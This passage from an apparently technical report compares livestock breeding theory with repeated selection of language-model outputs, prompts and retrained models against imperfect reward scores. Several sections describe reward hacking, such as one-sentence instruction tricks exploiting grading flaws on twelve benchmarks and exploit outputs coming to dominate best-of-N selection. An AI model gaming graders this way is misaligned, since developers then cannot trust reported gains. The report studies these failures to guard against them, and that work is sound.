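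Falconer also listed weaknesses in the experiment. It had no replicate lines, and its only unselected controls came in generation 7. The poor diet seems to have lost nutritional value in storage, because the controls grew 10% less on it than mice had at the start. Falconer also chose the split at generation 4 after seeing that the heritabilities first changed noticeably there. Comparing the four lines with the controls at generation 7 gave correlations of 0.75, 0.66, 0.57 and 0.19, so one was already far from the others.

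The result for fast growth is better supported, because an earlier, smaller experiment also found it. In both experiments, mice selected on the normal diet improved only on that diet, while mice selected on the poor diet improved on both diets. Falconer advised selecting animals under the worst conditions in which they will have to perform. Growth on the normal diet worked as a proxy for growth on the poor diet for a few generations, then stopped working.

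### How often do the forecasts fail?

Some experiments matched the theory. Reeve and Robertson selected fruit flies for wing length and for thorax length, and Bohren and colleagues report that the realized genetic correlations agreed well with the estimate from the unselected population. *Changing the relative size of the body parts of Drosophila by selection* notes that selecting on either part was an effective way to change the size of the whole body. If most of the genes involved affect overall size, there would be few trade-offs between the two traits, and Bohren and colleagues' model would predict a stable correlation.

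Selection on fruit fly bristles gave erratic results. When Clayton and colleagues selected for more bristles on one part of the body, the number on another part generally rose too, but when they selected for fewer, the number on the other part generally didn't change. They thought chance changes in gene frequency might have played a large role. Bohren and colleagues suggest another explanation, that variants raising both counts were rare at the start. Upward selection would make these variants more common and strengthen the correlation, while downward selection would eliminate them.

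Other failures were small or disappeared when the values were recalculated. After four generations of selection in chickens, Siegel found a realized correlation of about 0.55 when selecting on body weight and 0.45 when selecting on breast angle. Abplanalp and colleagues had reported values of 0.5 and 1.0 from a different experiment, but *Effects of selection for independent changes in two highly correlated body weight traits of mice* reports that one of its authors recalculated them and got 0.6 for both.

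Genetic correlations are also hard to measure. In Parker's small simulated populations, estimates from parents and offspring differed greatly from the true value, which Parker could calculate directly. Re-estimating the correlation in each generation is sound advice, but with few animals the new estimate may be worse than the old one.

Why the link changes is still an open question. *Quantitative genetics of selection response*, which describes an experiment that selected medaka fish on body size and maturity, says that researchers don't yet know whether models of several traits can predict evolution precisely. Laboratory experiments show that a correlated response can depart from its forecast within a few generations, but they provide much weaker evidence about the cause, because chance, a changing environment and the loss of shared variants can all produce similar results.

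### A hypothesis about language models

Language models have no gene frequencies, so this mechanism is only a hypothesis for them. Improvements that raise both the proxy and the target may run out first. Early rounds of selection and retraining might remove factual errors and unfinished answers, which lower both the reward model's score and the real quality. Once nearly every output avoids those faults, they no longer explain why one output scores higher than another. The remaining differences might come mostly from length, formatting or agreement with the user, and further selection would then favor those features.

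The correlation might also improve at first. If a model checks its work in only 5% of its answers, and checking raises both score and quality, then selection will make checking more common. The difference between checked and unchecked answers will account for a growing share of the variance in score and quality until about half the answers are checked, and a shrinking share after that.

The hypothesis requires the shared improvements to spread faster than the trade-offs. Breeding theory gives no reason to expect this in every case. In Bohren and colleagues' model, which spreads faster depends on the starting frequencies and the size of each effect. Retraining could also introduce improvements that none of the earlier outputs had.

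To tell whether shared improvements are running out or the reward model merely has exploitable errors at the very top, a developer could draw fresh, unselected outputs from the model after each round and score them on both proxy and target. In the first case, the rank curve should flatten or turn down across the whole range of ordinary outputs, so that even best-of-2 stops helping. In the second, the curve should keep its slope for ordinary outputs and turn down only among the highest scores. Drawing fewer outputs per prompt would help in the second case but would only delay the decline in the first, where the developer would need a different proxy.

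## What happens when models or prompts are selected round after round?

The simplest kind of repeated selection changes a model's instructions but not its weights, as in the loops that Hu and Tang studied. In their main experiments, the same Qwen2.5 model, with either 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, wrote the instructions and answered the test questions. In each round it was given the current instruction and four mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The best of these replaced the current instruction if it scored higher.

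The model had to sort questions into 50 types (TREC), sort bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), or solve school-level math problems (GSM8K). Each loop started from a one-sentence prompt, such as "Classify the question." The proxy was accuracy on 16, 64 or 256 questions, the same ones in every round, and the target was accuracy on 600 other questions. Every question had a known answer, so the proxy's error came mostly from which questions happened to be in the small set.

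### True and measured gains

Hu and Tang write a new version's measured gain over the current instruction as

measured gain = true gain + c + η

The error c is the same for all four new versions, because each is compared with the same current instruction on the same questions. If the current instruction does unusually well on those questions by chance, every new version looks worse than it is by the same amount. Like a judge's overall harshness, c can't change which version ranks first, but it can change whether the winner appears to beat the current instruction. The error η differs from version to version.

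The equivalent of heritability is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the true gains and e is the standard deviation of the separate errors. In an invented example, s is 5 points and e is 6.1 points when each version is tested on 16 questions, so the ratio is 0.40. The winner then scores 8.1 points above the average new version, but its real advantage is 3.3 points. With 256 questions, e falls to 1.5 points, and the winner's measured advantage is 5.4 points, of which 4.9 are real. In the actual loops with 16 questions, the real share was 1% to 51%, as reported earlier.

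A new version that beats the other new versions may still not improve on the current instruction. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of new versions beat the instruction they came from, depending on the setting, and the average change ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. The breeder's equation assumes that without selection, offspring would be as good on average as their parents. Here the new versions were worse on average, so the transmission term in Price's equation is negative.

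In the worst setting, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on TREC, new versions had an average effect of −13.5 points and a standard deviation of 7.1. Even with perfect measurement, the best of four would lower accuracy by about 6 points on average (−13.5 + 1.03 × 7.1). Such a loop makes progress only because it can reject all four. (The link to Price's equation and this calculation are original here.)

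Noise makes that choice less reliable. If a single new version lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of its total measurement error, it will still appear to be an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured gain averages about half a standard deviation.

Hu and Tang also consider a loop in which every new version is equally harmful and each round uses fresh questions. They prove that accuracy would drift downward even though every accepted change showed a gain. Writing more versions per round would speed up the decline, because at least one would be more likely to show a gain by chance.

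### Reusing the test questions

Most systems reuse their test questions, as Hu and Tang's loops did, so the simple theory doesn't hold. A farmer weighs each generation of lambs afresh, so a lucky weighing of a ewe doesn't affect how her lambs compare with one another. The loop keeps the current instruction's score, including any luck in it, and subtracts that score from every later challenger's. If the current instruction's score is 10 points too high, a challenger without similar luck must be more than 10 points better to win.

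Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. It may protect a loop from harmful changes, but it may also preserve an instruction that won partly by luck. The net effect depends on how much of the luck later versions share. An instruction that suits the 16 questions will probably have rewrites that suit them too. Reuse therefore turns measurement noise into something like persistent bias, because scoring the same instruction on the same questions repeats the error, and rewrites can inherit it. (This interpretation is original to this report.)

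The accepted changes fit this account. With 16 questions, the measured gain of changes accepted in the first round exceeded their true gain by 9.1 points on average. The theory, using estimates from a separate pilot, predicted 9.0. The agreement was close only on average. In one setting the excess was 1.9 points and the theory predicted 5.9. When a new version replaced an instruction that had already won on the same questions, the measured gain was too high by only 5.2 points, while the theory predicted 9.7.

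Smaller errors at each step still added up. The table shows how far the current instruction's score exceeded its accuracy on the 600 other questions, after subtracting the same difference for the starting instruction.

| Test questions | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 points | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

These figures come from a study by Hu and Tang, who wrote down their hypotheses before the first run. It covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs each. Before the starting difference is subtracted, final scores exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

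Using more questions also led to larger real gains on TREC, 24.2 points instead of 13.7 for the smaller model and 20.4 instead of 14.0 for the larger one. It made no detectable difference on GSM8K. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the proxy rose by 12.5 points while the target fell by 0.6, a drop too small to distinguish from no change. The noise mostly produced proxy gains without matching real gains and sometimes slowed real progress, but it didn't clearly make the instructions worse.

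### Stricter rules for accepting changes

One way to keep noise from letting bad changes through is to demand stronger evidence. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested a rule that treats each comparison as a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. When only one of the two instructions gets a question right, the stake grows by half if it was the new one and shrinks by half if it was the old one. The loop accepts the new instruction only if the stake reaches 20.

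ZayxShawn ran loops with small Qwen2.5 models and 40 reused questions, and planted one large improvement among many noisy changes. The usual rule, which accepts any version that scores better, accepted about three changes per run. Between 30% and 42% of those brought no improvement on 120 fresh questions. The strict rule accepted only the real improvement. In runs with no large improvement, the usual rule accepted 13 to 21 useless changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

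Hu and Tang's results over whole runs were less encouraging, since none of the three stricter rules they tested did better than the usual one. With 16 questions, a rule that estimated each version's true gain from pilot data ended 2.1 points (± 1.1) below the usual rule. Choosing a winner on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points (± 1.2) below. Using a standard statistical test lowered the score on TREC by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger, because only three changes passed the test in 16 runs.

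The two studies conflict less than they seem to. ZayxShawn's planted improvement raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so even a strict rule could find it. With ordinary improvements and few questions, a strict rule rejects good changes along with bad ones. The usual rule may also already be stricter than it looks because questions are reused. Harmful drift appeared in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs but not in the runs they had planned in advance.

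Exaggerated scores also occur in more complex loops. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, the instruction-rewriting program, with newer Qwen models and 16 validation questions. On TREC, its selection score rose by 38.8 points and true accuracy by 19.2. When they started GEPA from its own best earlier result, the selection score rose by 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but true accuracy rose by 1.6 and 4.1 points, respectively.

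### When only exploits stand out

A larger study found the same problem in agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,030 independent runs of methods that improve an agent's instructions, memory or supporting code. It also found that, on command-line tasks, common ways of choosing between two sets of written instructions picked the better set 45% to 50% of the time, no better than chance.

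Better instructions did exist, but the real improvements were small and hard to identify. With a two-hour limit per task, picking the strongest of 100 sets for each task would have raised the estimated success rate from 49.2% to 61.8%. Only about 3 points of that gain exceeded what luck would produce if all 100 sets were equally good.

Some published gains are much larger than that. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest ones on twelve benchmarks and found that adding one sentence to the original instructions recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The sentence typically exploited a flaw in the grading, such as a program that accepted only one answer format. After they fixed the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

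These gains came from persistent bias in a fixed proxy, whereas the failure to recognize small improvements came from measurement noise. The two problems make each other worse. A trick that raises the score on nearly every question stands out even in a noisy test, but an improvement that helps on only a few questions doesn't. In breeding terms, the trick's effect on the score has high heritability, while the improvement's effect has low heritability. Noise therefore doesn't protect against such tricks, and it may leave them as the only changes that selection can find.

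A language model acting as judge can also fail to identify the better candidate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes loops that repeatedly revise a computer-readable version of a table. When two versions differed, the one the judge chose was better by an independent measure only 48% to 49% of the time. These figures don't show whether noise or bias caused the errors. On the two datasets, 54% and 64% of the judge's calls involved identical versions, so there was no difference to select on.

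### Retraining on winners with the same score

When a developer repeatedly retrains a model on its best outputs, selection compounds with each round. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that applying best-of-N to a model that already produces best-of-N outputs is the same as applying best-of-N² to the original model. For example, the best of four outputs, each already the best of four, is the best of sixteen. If the model copies the winners perfectly and the score never changes, M rounds are equivalent to a single best-of-N^M.

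Mild selection can therefore become dangerous within a few rounds. The next table applies this rule to the earlier example in which 1% of outputs are exploits, with best-of-4 in every round. (The calculation is original here.)

| Rounds | Equivalent N | Outputs that are exploits | Average target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 16 | 15% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 64 | 47% | 0.14 |
| 4 | 256 | 92% | −0.82 |

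The target rises and then falls, as in the previous section's breeding model, but here it falls because the model moves up a rank curve that turned down near the top from the start, not because helpful variants have run out. A decline over several rounds therefore isn't by itself evidence that the genetic correlation is changing.

Perfect copying also uses up variation much faster than breeding does. If scores are normal, one round of best-of-16 leaves about 30% of the variance in the proxy, and a second leaves about 15%. In Dekkers' livestock example, the additive variance settled at 73%, because reproduction kept creating new differences. A model that only imitates winners has no equivalent source of variation. (This comparison is also original.)

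Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a more general result for models that retrain only on selected outputs. They assume a person picks one output from several, with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the output's reward. In each round, the average of e^r rises by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^r. Eventually the average reaches the highest level the original model could produce, and the variance falls to zero.

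The Robertson-Price identity explains why the variance matters. When a person chooses among very many outputs, an output's fitness is proportional to e^r, so the covariance between relative fitness and e^r is the variance of e^r divided by its average. Selection stops once all outputs have the same reward, even if they still differ on the target. (This derivation is original here.)

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated their theory with toy data and small images, not language models, and found that retraining amplified the reward's biases. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports a similar drift with small images of ten kinds of objects. Over rounds of ordinary selection, the model produced more and more airplanes, the most preferred kind. In both studies, the same proxy caused persistent bias and loss of variation.

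Mixing real data into each round limits how far the model can drift, according to Ferbach and colleagues' theory. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) argues that adding real data only partly restores variety, and proposes alternating between conflicting rewards instead.

Variation can also disappear by chance, as a useful gene variant can vanish from a small herd. *RefMix* (2026), a study of image models, considers a group of good outputs that the model produces with probability p. The chance that at least one appears among N samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is under 8% if p is 0.5% and N is 16. When none appears, the model gets no direct training on such outputs, so they tend to become rarer still.

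### Losing variety in language models

There is less evidence on loss of variety in language models, but it suggests the same pattern. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, repeatedly retrained a model on its own logic expressions, whose correctness they could check exactly. The outputs remained correct but became less varied. Adding fresh data slowed the loss of variety but did not stop it.

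Rewarding only correct answers doesn't prevent this narrowing. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that in a simplified form of reinforcement learning, a correct solution is more likely to gain probability if the model already produced it often. Common solutions therefore tend to displace rare ones, even when the proxy scores both correctly.

A developer can maintain some variety. *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) trained several copies of a model in different roles. The copies' answers stayed more diverse over the rounds than those of a single model, while accuracy on math problems improved. Accuracy rose with diversity for both Phi-3 and Mistral, though this correlation doesn't prove that diversity caused the improvement.

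*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual math problems to see what a model gained and lost over three rounds of training on its own filtered answers. One filter kept only answers that matched the known correct one, so the fixed proxy was very close to the target. Another kept answers that agreed with the majority of the model's attempts.

The original Qwen3-8B model solved each of 22 problems at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Self-training improved results on at most two of them, while training on a stronger model's answers improved results on 8 to 11. This resembles a selection limit in breeding, where the stronger model corresponds to an animal brought in from outside the breeding population.

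Self-training also made the model worse on 88 to 106 of 1,163 problems that it had solved about half the time before training. An untrained model measured the same way appeared to get worse on only 8. The researchers chose these problems to make losses easy to see, so the rate would be lower on an ordinary test. But losses occurred even when the filter used correct answers, so bias in the proxy can't fully explain them.

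Measurement noise could easily have hidden or imitated these changes. When Xu and colleagues tested the untrained model twice on the same 200 problems, with one answer to each, the model failed nine problems in the second test that it had solved in the first, and solved six that it had failed.

### A fresh reward model in every round

Developers can also update the proxy between rounds, by collecting new comparisons of the current model's outputs and training a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues derived a forecast for this approach from their 2022 experiments on reinforcement learning. Their formula for reinforcement learning differs from the one for best-of-N. After training moves the model a distance d = √KL, the average gold score has risen by

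R = d(α − β log d)

Now suppose the developer divides the same distance into k rounds, each covering d/k, and trains a new reward model for each. Every round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the sum is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Refreshing the reward model therefore adds β·d·log k. The gain comes from stopping before each reward model's errors grow too large. Each extra round adds less than the one before, with 0.69βd from the second, 0.41βd from the third and 0.29βd from the fourth. The term containing α doesn't change, so refreshing removes none of the error already present at the start of each round. In breeding terms, it restores the original correlation between proxy and target but doesn't improve on it.

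The forecast assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that distances add across rounds. Gao and colleagues warn that the forecast must fail beyond some number of rounds. The formula applies only to reinforcement learning, so it can't predict the results of repeated best-of-N.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of reinforcement learning, updating the reward model each round. They trained a 410-million-parameter language model and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label new comparisons each round. In the first round, the gold score eventually fell below its starting level. When they restarted from the original language model each round, later reward models prevented this drop, and the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed. Gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after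 four.

The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons so far, which meant four times as much data by the fourth round. The extra data alone can't explain the improvement, because reward models trained only on the newest comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, with no more data. New comparisons of the current model's outputs evidently correct some of the bias that earlier selection had exploited.

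This success doesn't confirm Gao and colleagues' formula, because restarting from the original model prevents distances from adding up. The formula describes a model that continues from the previous round's endpoint, which was the worst approach in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. That model overoptimized in the first two rounds, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A model that restarted each round kept improving, even though comparisons were collected in the same way.

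Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning the model's outputs had become too uniform. A better reward model can correct the previous one's bias, but it can't select good outputs that the language model no longer produces. The assumption that α and β stay constant therefore failed in the case the formula was meant to describe. Starting each round partway between the old and new models worked better on average but didn't fix the most overoptimized runs.

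A related problem affects direct preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Training limits how far the new model moves from a reference model, which in the repeated version is usually the previous round's model. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that errors learned from noisy comparisons then become part of the next round's starting point. If so, later models would inherit a persistent bias even when the comparisons are new.

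What a model carries forward also matters in loops without retraining. *JET* (2026) compares a fixed judge, which always uses the same grading criteria, with an improved, "evolved" judge in 40-round searches for better agent programs. When both judges chose among programs from searches guided by the fixed judge, the fixed judge missed the best available program in 17 of the 40 rounds on average, and the evolved judge never did. But using the evolved judge only for the final choice closed just 10% of the gap between searches guided by the fixed judge and those guided by the evolved judge. Most of the evolved judge's advantage came from guiding the search toward better programs.

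## How hard should one select?

The best N depends on the proxy, so it makes sense to repair the proxy before choosing N. At large N, even a modest improvement in the proxy can help as much as generating thousands of extra outputs. Breeders make this kind of repair when selection for one trait also increases an unwanted one, by measuring the unwanted trait and giving it a weight in their selection index.

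### What it costs to hold length still

In *Restricted Selection Indices* (1959), Kempthorne and Nordskog worked out how to improve some traits while holding another at its current average. The breeder picks the index with the largest expected gain among those that have zero covariance with the heritable part of the restricted trait.

Best-of-N needs only a simple version. Let P be an answer's proxy score and L its length, both in standard deviations among answers to the same prompt. The index is P − bL. If score and length have a correlation of ρ, the covariance between the index and length is ρ − b, so setting b = ρ stops selection from changing the average length. If r is the proxy-target correlation and m is the correlation between length and the target, the index's correlation with the target is

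(r − mρ)/√(1 − ρ²)

Under joint normality, the target gain is proportional to this correlation at every N. The table takes the earlier length example, with r = 0.5 and ρ = 0.6, and varies m. Its last two columns show the best index a developer could build from score and length without any restriction. (The application to length and these calculations are original to this report.)

| Length-target correlation (m) | Score alone | Length held still | Best index | Length weight in best index |
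|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.56 | −0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.56 | +1.00 |

If length is unrelated to quality, holding length fixed is the best possible choice. Once m exceeds 0.17, it is worse than using the unadjusted score, and at m = 0.3 it loses a fifth of the target gain. In general, holding length fixed lowers the squared correlation by m² from its best possible value.

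Selecting the best of 16 on the score alone would lengthen answers by 1.06 standard deviations. With m = 0.1, selecting on the best index would still lengthen them by about 0.3 standard deviations, because longer answers are slightly better.

Breeders face a similar trade-off. In *Genetic change of multiple traits*, van der Werf (2005) considers cattle whose owner values a kilogram of weight at 1 and a kilogram of daily feed at −4. With a selection intensity of 1, the best index adds 6.68 kg of weight per round and raises feed intake by 0.28 kg a day. To stop feed intake from rising, the breeder would have to select as if a kilogram of daily feed were valued at between −8 and −10, and the weight gain would fall to between 5.4 and 4.3 kg.

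For this reason, van der Werf considers restricted indices generally inferior when the breeder knows what each trait is worth. They make more sense when a trait has an ideal value, as when a developer's users want answers of a certain length.

Any correction also requires estimates of the correlations, which may be wrong. In one of van der Werf's examples, using information on a second trait makes selection 8% more accurate if the breeder uses the true correlations of 0.5. If the breeder wrongly assumes −0.2, accuracy is 16% lower than with the first trait alone. Small corrections are the hardest to justify because they require the most data. To benefit from a second trait that could improve the response by 19%, the breeder needs a few hundred observations to estimate the correlations, but more than 10,000 if the trait could improve it by only 0.5%.

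### Length-corrected reward models

The closest equivalent for language models comes from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). It estimates the average score of outputs of similar length and subtracts that average from each output's score. This is a restricted index that fits the effect of length with a curve instead of a straight line. Across 33 reward models, the correction raised the average score on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, by 3.11 points, with the largest gains in strongly biased models.

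The method assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length, which is the case m = 0. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. It examines a critic, a model that scores solutions, on 16,384 attempts at problems with checkable answers. The average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of solutions to 0.13 for those that reached the length limit. Accuracy fell by nearly the same amount, from 0.92 to 0.14, so subtracting the whole trend would have removed much of the information about correctness in the critic's scores.

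The score was still biased, this time toward short answers. Among solutions to the same problem that were all right or all wrong, score and length had a correlation of −0.43. Only this part of the relationship between score and length should be removed, and estimating it requires knowing which solutions are correct. When the researchers trained a model on partly corrected scores, its answers became longer or shorter, depending on which the remaining bias favored.

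Corrections made without using correct answers may also remove too little bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that its corrected reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.468 with length, the lowest of the methods it compared. Some of that correlation may reflect real differences in quality.

Removing length also strengthens selection on everything else in the score. Suppose that, in the example above, the score has a correlation of 0.2 with confident wording. If confidence is unrelated to length, holding length still raises that correlation to 0.25, because the same tilt toward confidence is now a larger share of a less variable score. If longer answers also tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.3, it rises to 0.48. Best-of-16 would then raise confidence by 0.84 standard deviations instead of 0.35.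 (This derivation is original here.)

*Reward Bias Substitution* found such a shift in reinforcement learning. Penalizing length while training a 3-billion-parameter model made its answers shorter but also more confident, and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The paper also surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out a similar shift. It recommends testing a correction on selected or retrained outputs, and tracking features such as confidence and sycophancy alongside length.

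A length correction can work well in training. In an experiment in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A reward that took length into account kept the average at 1,178 and raised the model's score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8.

Even a correct restriction can fail at large N. Zero covariance between length and the index keeps average length constant only if their relationship is linear. If the few highest-scoring answers are all very long, stronger selection will lengthen answers again.

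### Capping N

A developer who can't repair the score can draw fewer outputs. *Whether or Where?* tests a rule for when to do this, and how many to draw, on its 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 answers per prompt. The rule uses half of the prompts. If the four top-scoring answers are less accurate than the average answer on that half, the rule caps N at whichever of eight values between 1 and 32 gives the highest accuracy there. Otherwise N stays at 32. The paper then measures accuracy on the other half, and repeats the test with the halves swapped.

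Over all 65 combinations, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68). Nearly all of this gain came from the six combinations whose top answers were worse than average, where the cap raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points (6 × 9.2/65 = 0.85). On four of those six, the best N was 1, so no moderate N would have helped, and the right decision was to stop using that reward model for that task.

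The researchers also tried a softer version of best-of-N. It always draws 32 answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the answer's rank on a scale from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and at large λ the method nearly always picks the top answer. With λ tuned on the same half of the data, this method gained 0.68 points overall and 9.2 on the six flagged combinations. The difference between the two methods was too small to distinguish from zero.

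Plain pairwise accuracy predicted where a cap would help nearly as well as the top four answers did, because the reward models that failed were poor at ranking in general. The top four of 32 answers are also an eighth of the total, so they are not an extreme group. The comparison was imprecise because a cap clearly helped in only nine of 130 tests.

The spread of the highest scores, which a developer can measure without labels, was a worse predictor than chance. A wide spread could come from excellent or terrible answers, and a developer can't tell which from the scores alone.

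The benchmark therefore supports first measuring pairwise accuracy on the actual task, with pairs of answers to the same prompt. It doesn't support raising N beyond 32 without a further test, such as labeling the winners themselves. Suppose a developer finds the best of 16 and the best of 256 for each of 500 prompts, and the two winners differ in correctness on a fifth of the prompts. Labeling at most 1,000 answers then measures the change in accuracy to within about 4 percentage points. (This calculation is original to this report.) A reward model trained on few comparisons should be tested this way at a smaller N, because the gains from selecting with it run out sooner.

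### Selecting more cautiously

A cap on N weakens all selection, even if only a few outputs are dangerous. In the earlier example where 1% of outputs are exploits, best-of-N peaks at N = 13, with an average target of 0.61. If the developer instead generates a large batch and returns a random answer from the top 9% of scores, the average target is 0.71.

The random pick does better because best-of-13 favors the very highest scores, where the exploits are, and sometimes settles for a mediocre answer when all 13 are poor. The random pick makes every answer in the top 9% about 11 times as likely as before, and no answer more likely than that. Exploits therefore can't exceed 11% of the selected outputs, however large the batch. (This comparison is original to this report.)

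*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues, 2025) introduces InferenceTimePessimism, a rule with a similar limit. The rule gives an answer zero weight if its score r̂ is below a cutoff c, and a weight of (r̂ − c)/β above it. It sets c so that the weights average 1, then picks an answer at random in proportion to its weight. If scores are bounded, no weight can exceed 1 + (highest possible score − average score)/β. Drawing more answers makes the cutoff more precise but doesn't keep pushing the selection toward extreme scores. The paper proves that performance under this rule doesn't get worse as N grows, but the developer still has to choose β, and a large β gives up much of the benefit of selection.

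Yu and colleagues argue that this approach is too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers equally, including good ones. Their method, *caution*, penalizes each answer separately. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers before scoring it, and the researchers trained a small network to predict those numbers for ordinary answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike those the network trained on, so the method subtracts a multiple of the squared error from the answer's score.

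The network was trained only on answers to GSM8K's school-level math problems and tested on three problem sets. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best N and at N = 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

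The penalty reduced the fall in accuracy on all three sets. But on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, the best method was to choose the most typical answer without using the reward model's score. That suggests the reward model scored answers to those problems poorly, so the results are weaker evidence of how much the penalty would help with a good reward model. The penalty also had to be strong to help much. On GSM8K, giving it 20% of the total weight raised accuracy at N = 512 by only 1.3 points, while giving it 80% raised accuracy by nearly 10.

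Caution can't detect errors in ordinary-looking answers, such as moderate padding, and it may reject an answer that is unusual because it is unusually good.

Breeders account for uncertainty by shrinking an animal's estimated breeding value toward the average when they have little information about it, and then ranking animals on the shrunken estimates. Van der Werf asks which of two bulls to choose if both have the same estimate, but one estimate is based on many offspring and the other only on the bull's parents. Their future calves have the same expected value, so the choice depends on the breeder's attitude to risk.

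The same reasoning applies to model outputs. Suppose one answer scores 3 points above average and another 4, but the developer expects 60% of the first answer's advantage to be real and only 30% of the second's. The expected advantages are 1.8 and 1.2, so the first answer is the better choice. An ordinary reward model doesn't shrink its scores for unfamiliar answers, which is a good reason to add a penalty. Once the scores are properly shrunk, a further penalty protects against bad outcomes but lowers the average target. (This application is original here.)

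### Tuning the strength

Each of these methods has a setting to choose. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune chooses it from a sample of outputs with known target values, by finding where stronger selection stops raising the target. For best-of-N, that means solving

∫ Q(u) · u^(N−1) · (1 + N ln u) du = 0

where Q is the rank curve and the integral runs from 0 to 1. A small increase in N makes an answer more likely to win if its rank u is above e^(−1/N), and less likely if it is below. At N = 13 the dividing line is at the 93rd percentile. The equation holds when the answers that gain probability are, on average, no better than those that lose it. If the rank curve turns more than once, the equation can have several solutions, and the developer has to compare them.

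The same researchers also proposed Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers for each prompt and keeps the top scorer. The average number of draws need not be a whole number, so a developer can adjust the strength of selection more finely than with best-of-N. They report that tuning reduced overoptimization on math, reasoning and human-preference tasks.

The method in *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) does not need known target values. It estimates how heavy the upper tail of the reward scores is, and uses the estimate to choose a selection rule between best-of-N and a pessimistic one. This helps when nobody can check the answers, but it assumes that the kind of error can be inferred from the scores. *Whether or Where?* gives a reason to doubt this, because the spread of top scores was a poor predictor in that study. However, the spread is a much cruder measure than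 the tail estimate, and the benchmark lacked the data needed to test Best-of-Tails itself.

### Putting fertility in the index

All these settings can go out of date, because retraining changes both the outputs and how the proxy relates to the target. Measuring the target late can let harm build up, as in American dairy breeding, where decades of selection for milk had made cows slower to conceive by the time fertility entered the index.

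The national index added cow fertility in 2003, initially with only about 7% of the total emphasis (VanRaden 2004, *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit*). American breeders began to make wide use of genomic selection, which estimates an animal's breeding value from its DNA, around 2009. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016) report that genetic trends in fertility in US Holsteins were close to zero before breeders adopted genomic selection, and large and favorable afterward. The yearly genetic gain rose three- to fourfold for traits of low heritability, such as fertility, and by 50–100% for milk, fat and protein yield. Breeders improved both milk and fertility despite the unfavorable correlation between them.

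Giving fertility a weight in the index wasn't enough by itself, probably because fertility is hard to measure. Its heritability is only about 0.04, so by the progeny-test formula given earlier, records on 100 daughters would predict a bull's breeding value for fertility with an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.93 for a trait with a heritability of 0.25. Van der Werf explains that estimates based on little information vary less between animals, so they influence the ranking less even when the trait is valuable. A developer who adds a noisy measure of honesty to a reward score should expect the same problem.

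A developer can re-estimate r after every round from fresh, unselected outputs, whereas the dairy breeders needed decades of records to see the damage. About 1,000 labeled outputs, several per prompt, would measure an r of 0.5 to within roughly 0.05 (this report's own estimate). The index weights also need to be re-estimated from these outputs, because the length correction that suited the first model may be wrong for the third. Labeling some of the selected outputs as well would reveal errors too rare to appear in a random sample.

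### Selecting hens by the cage

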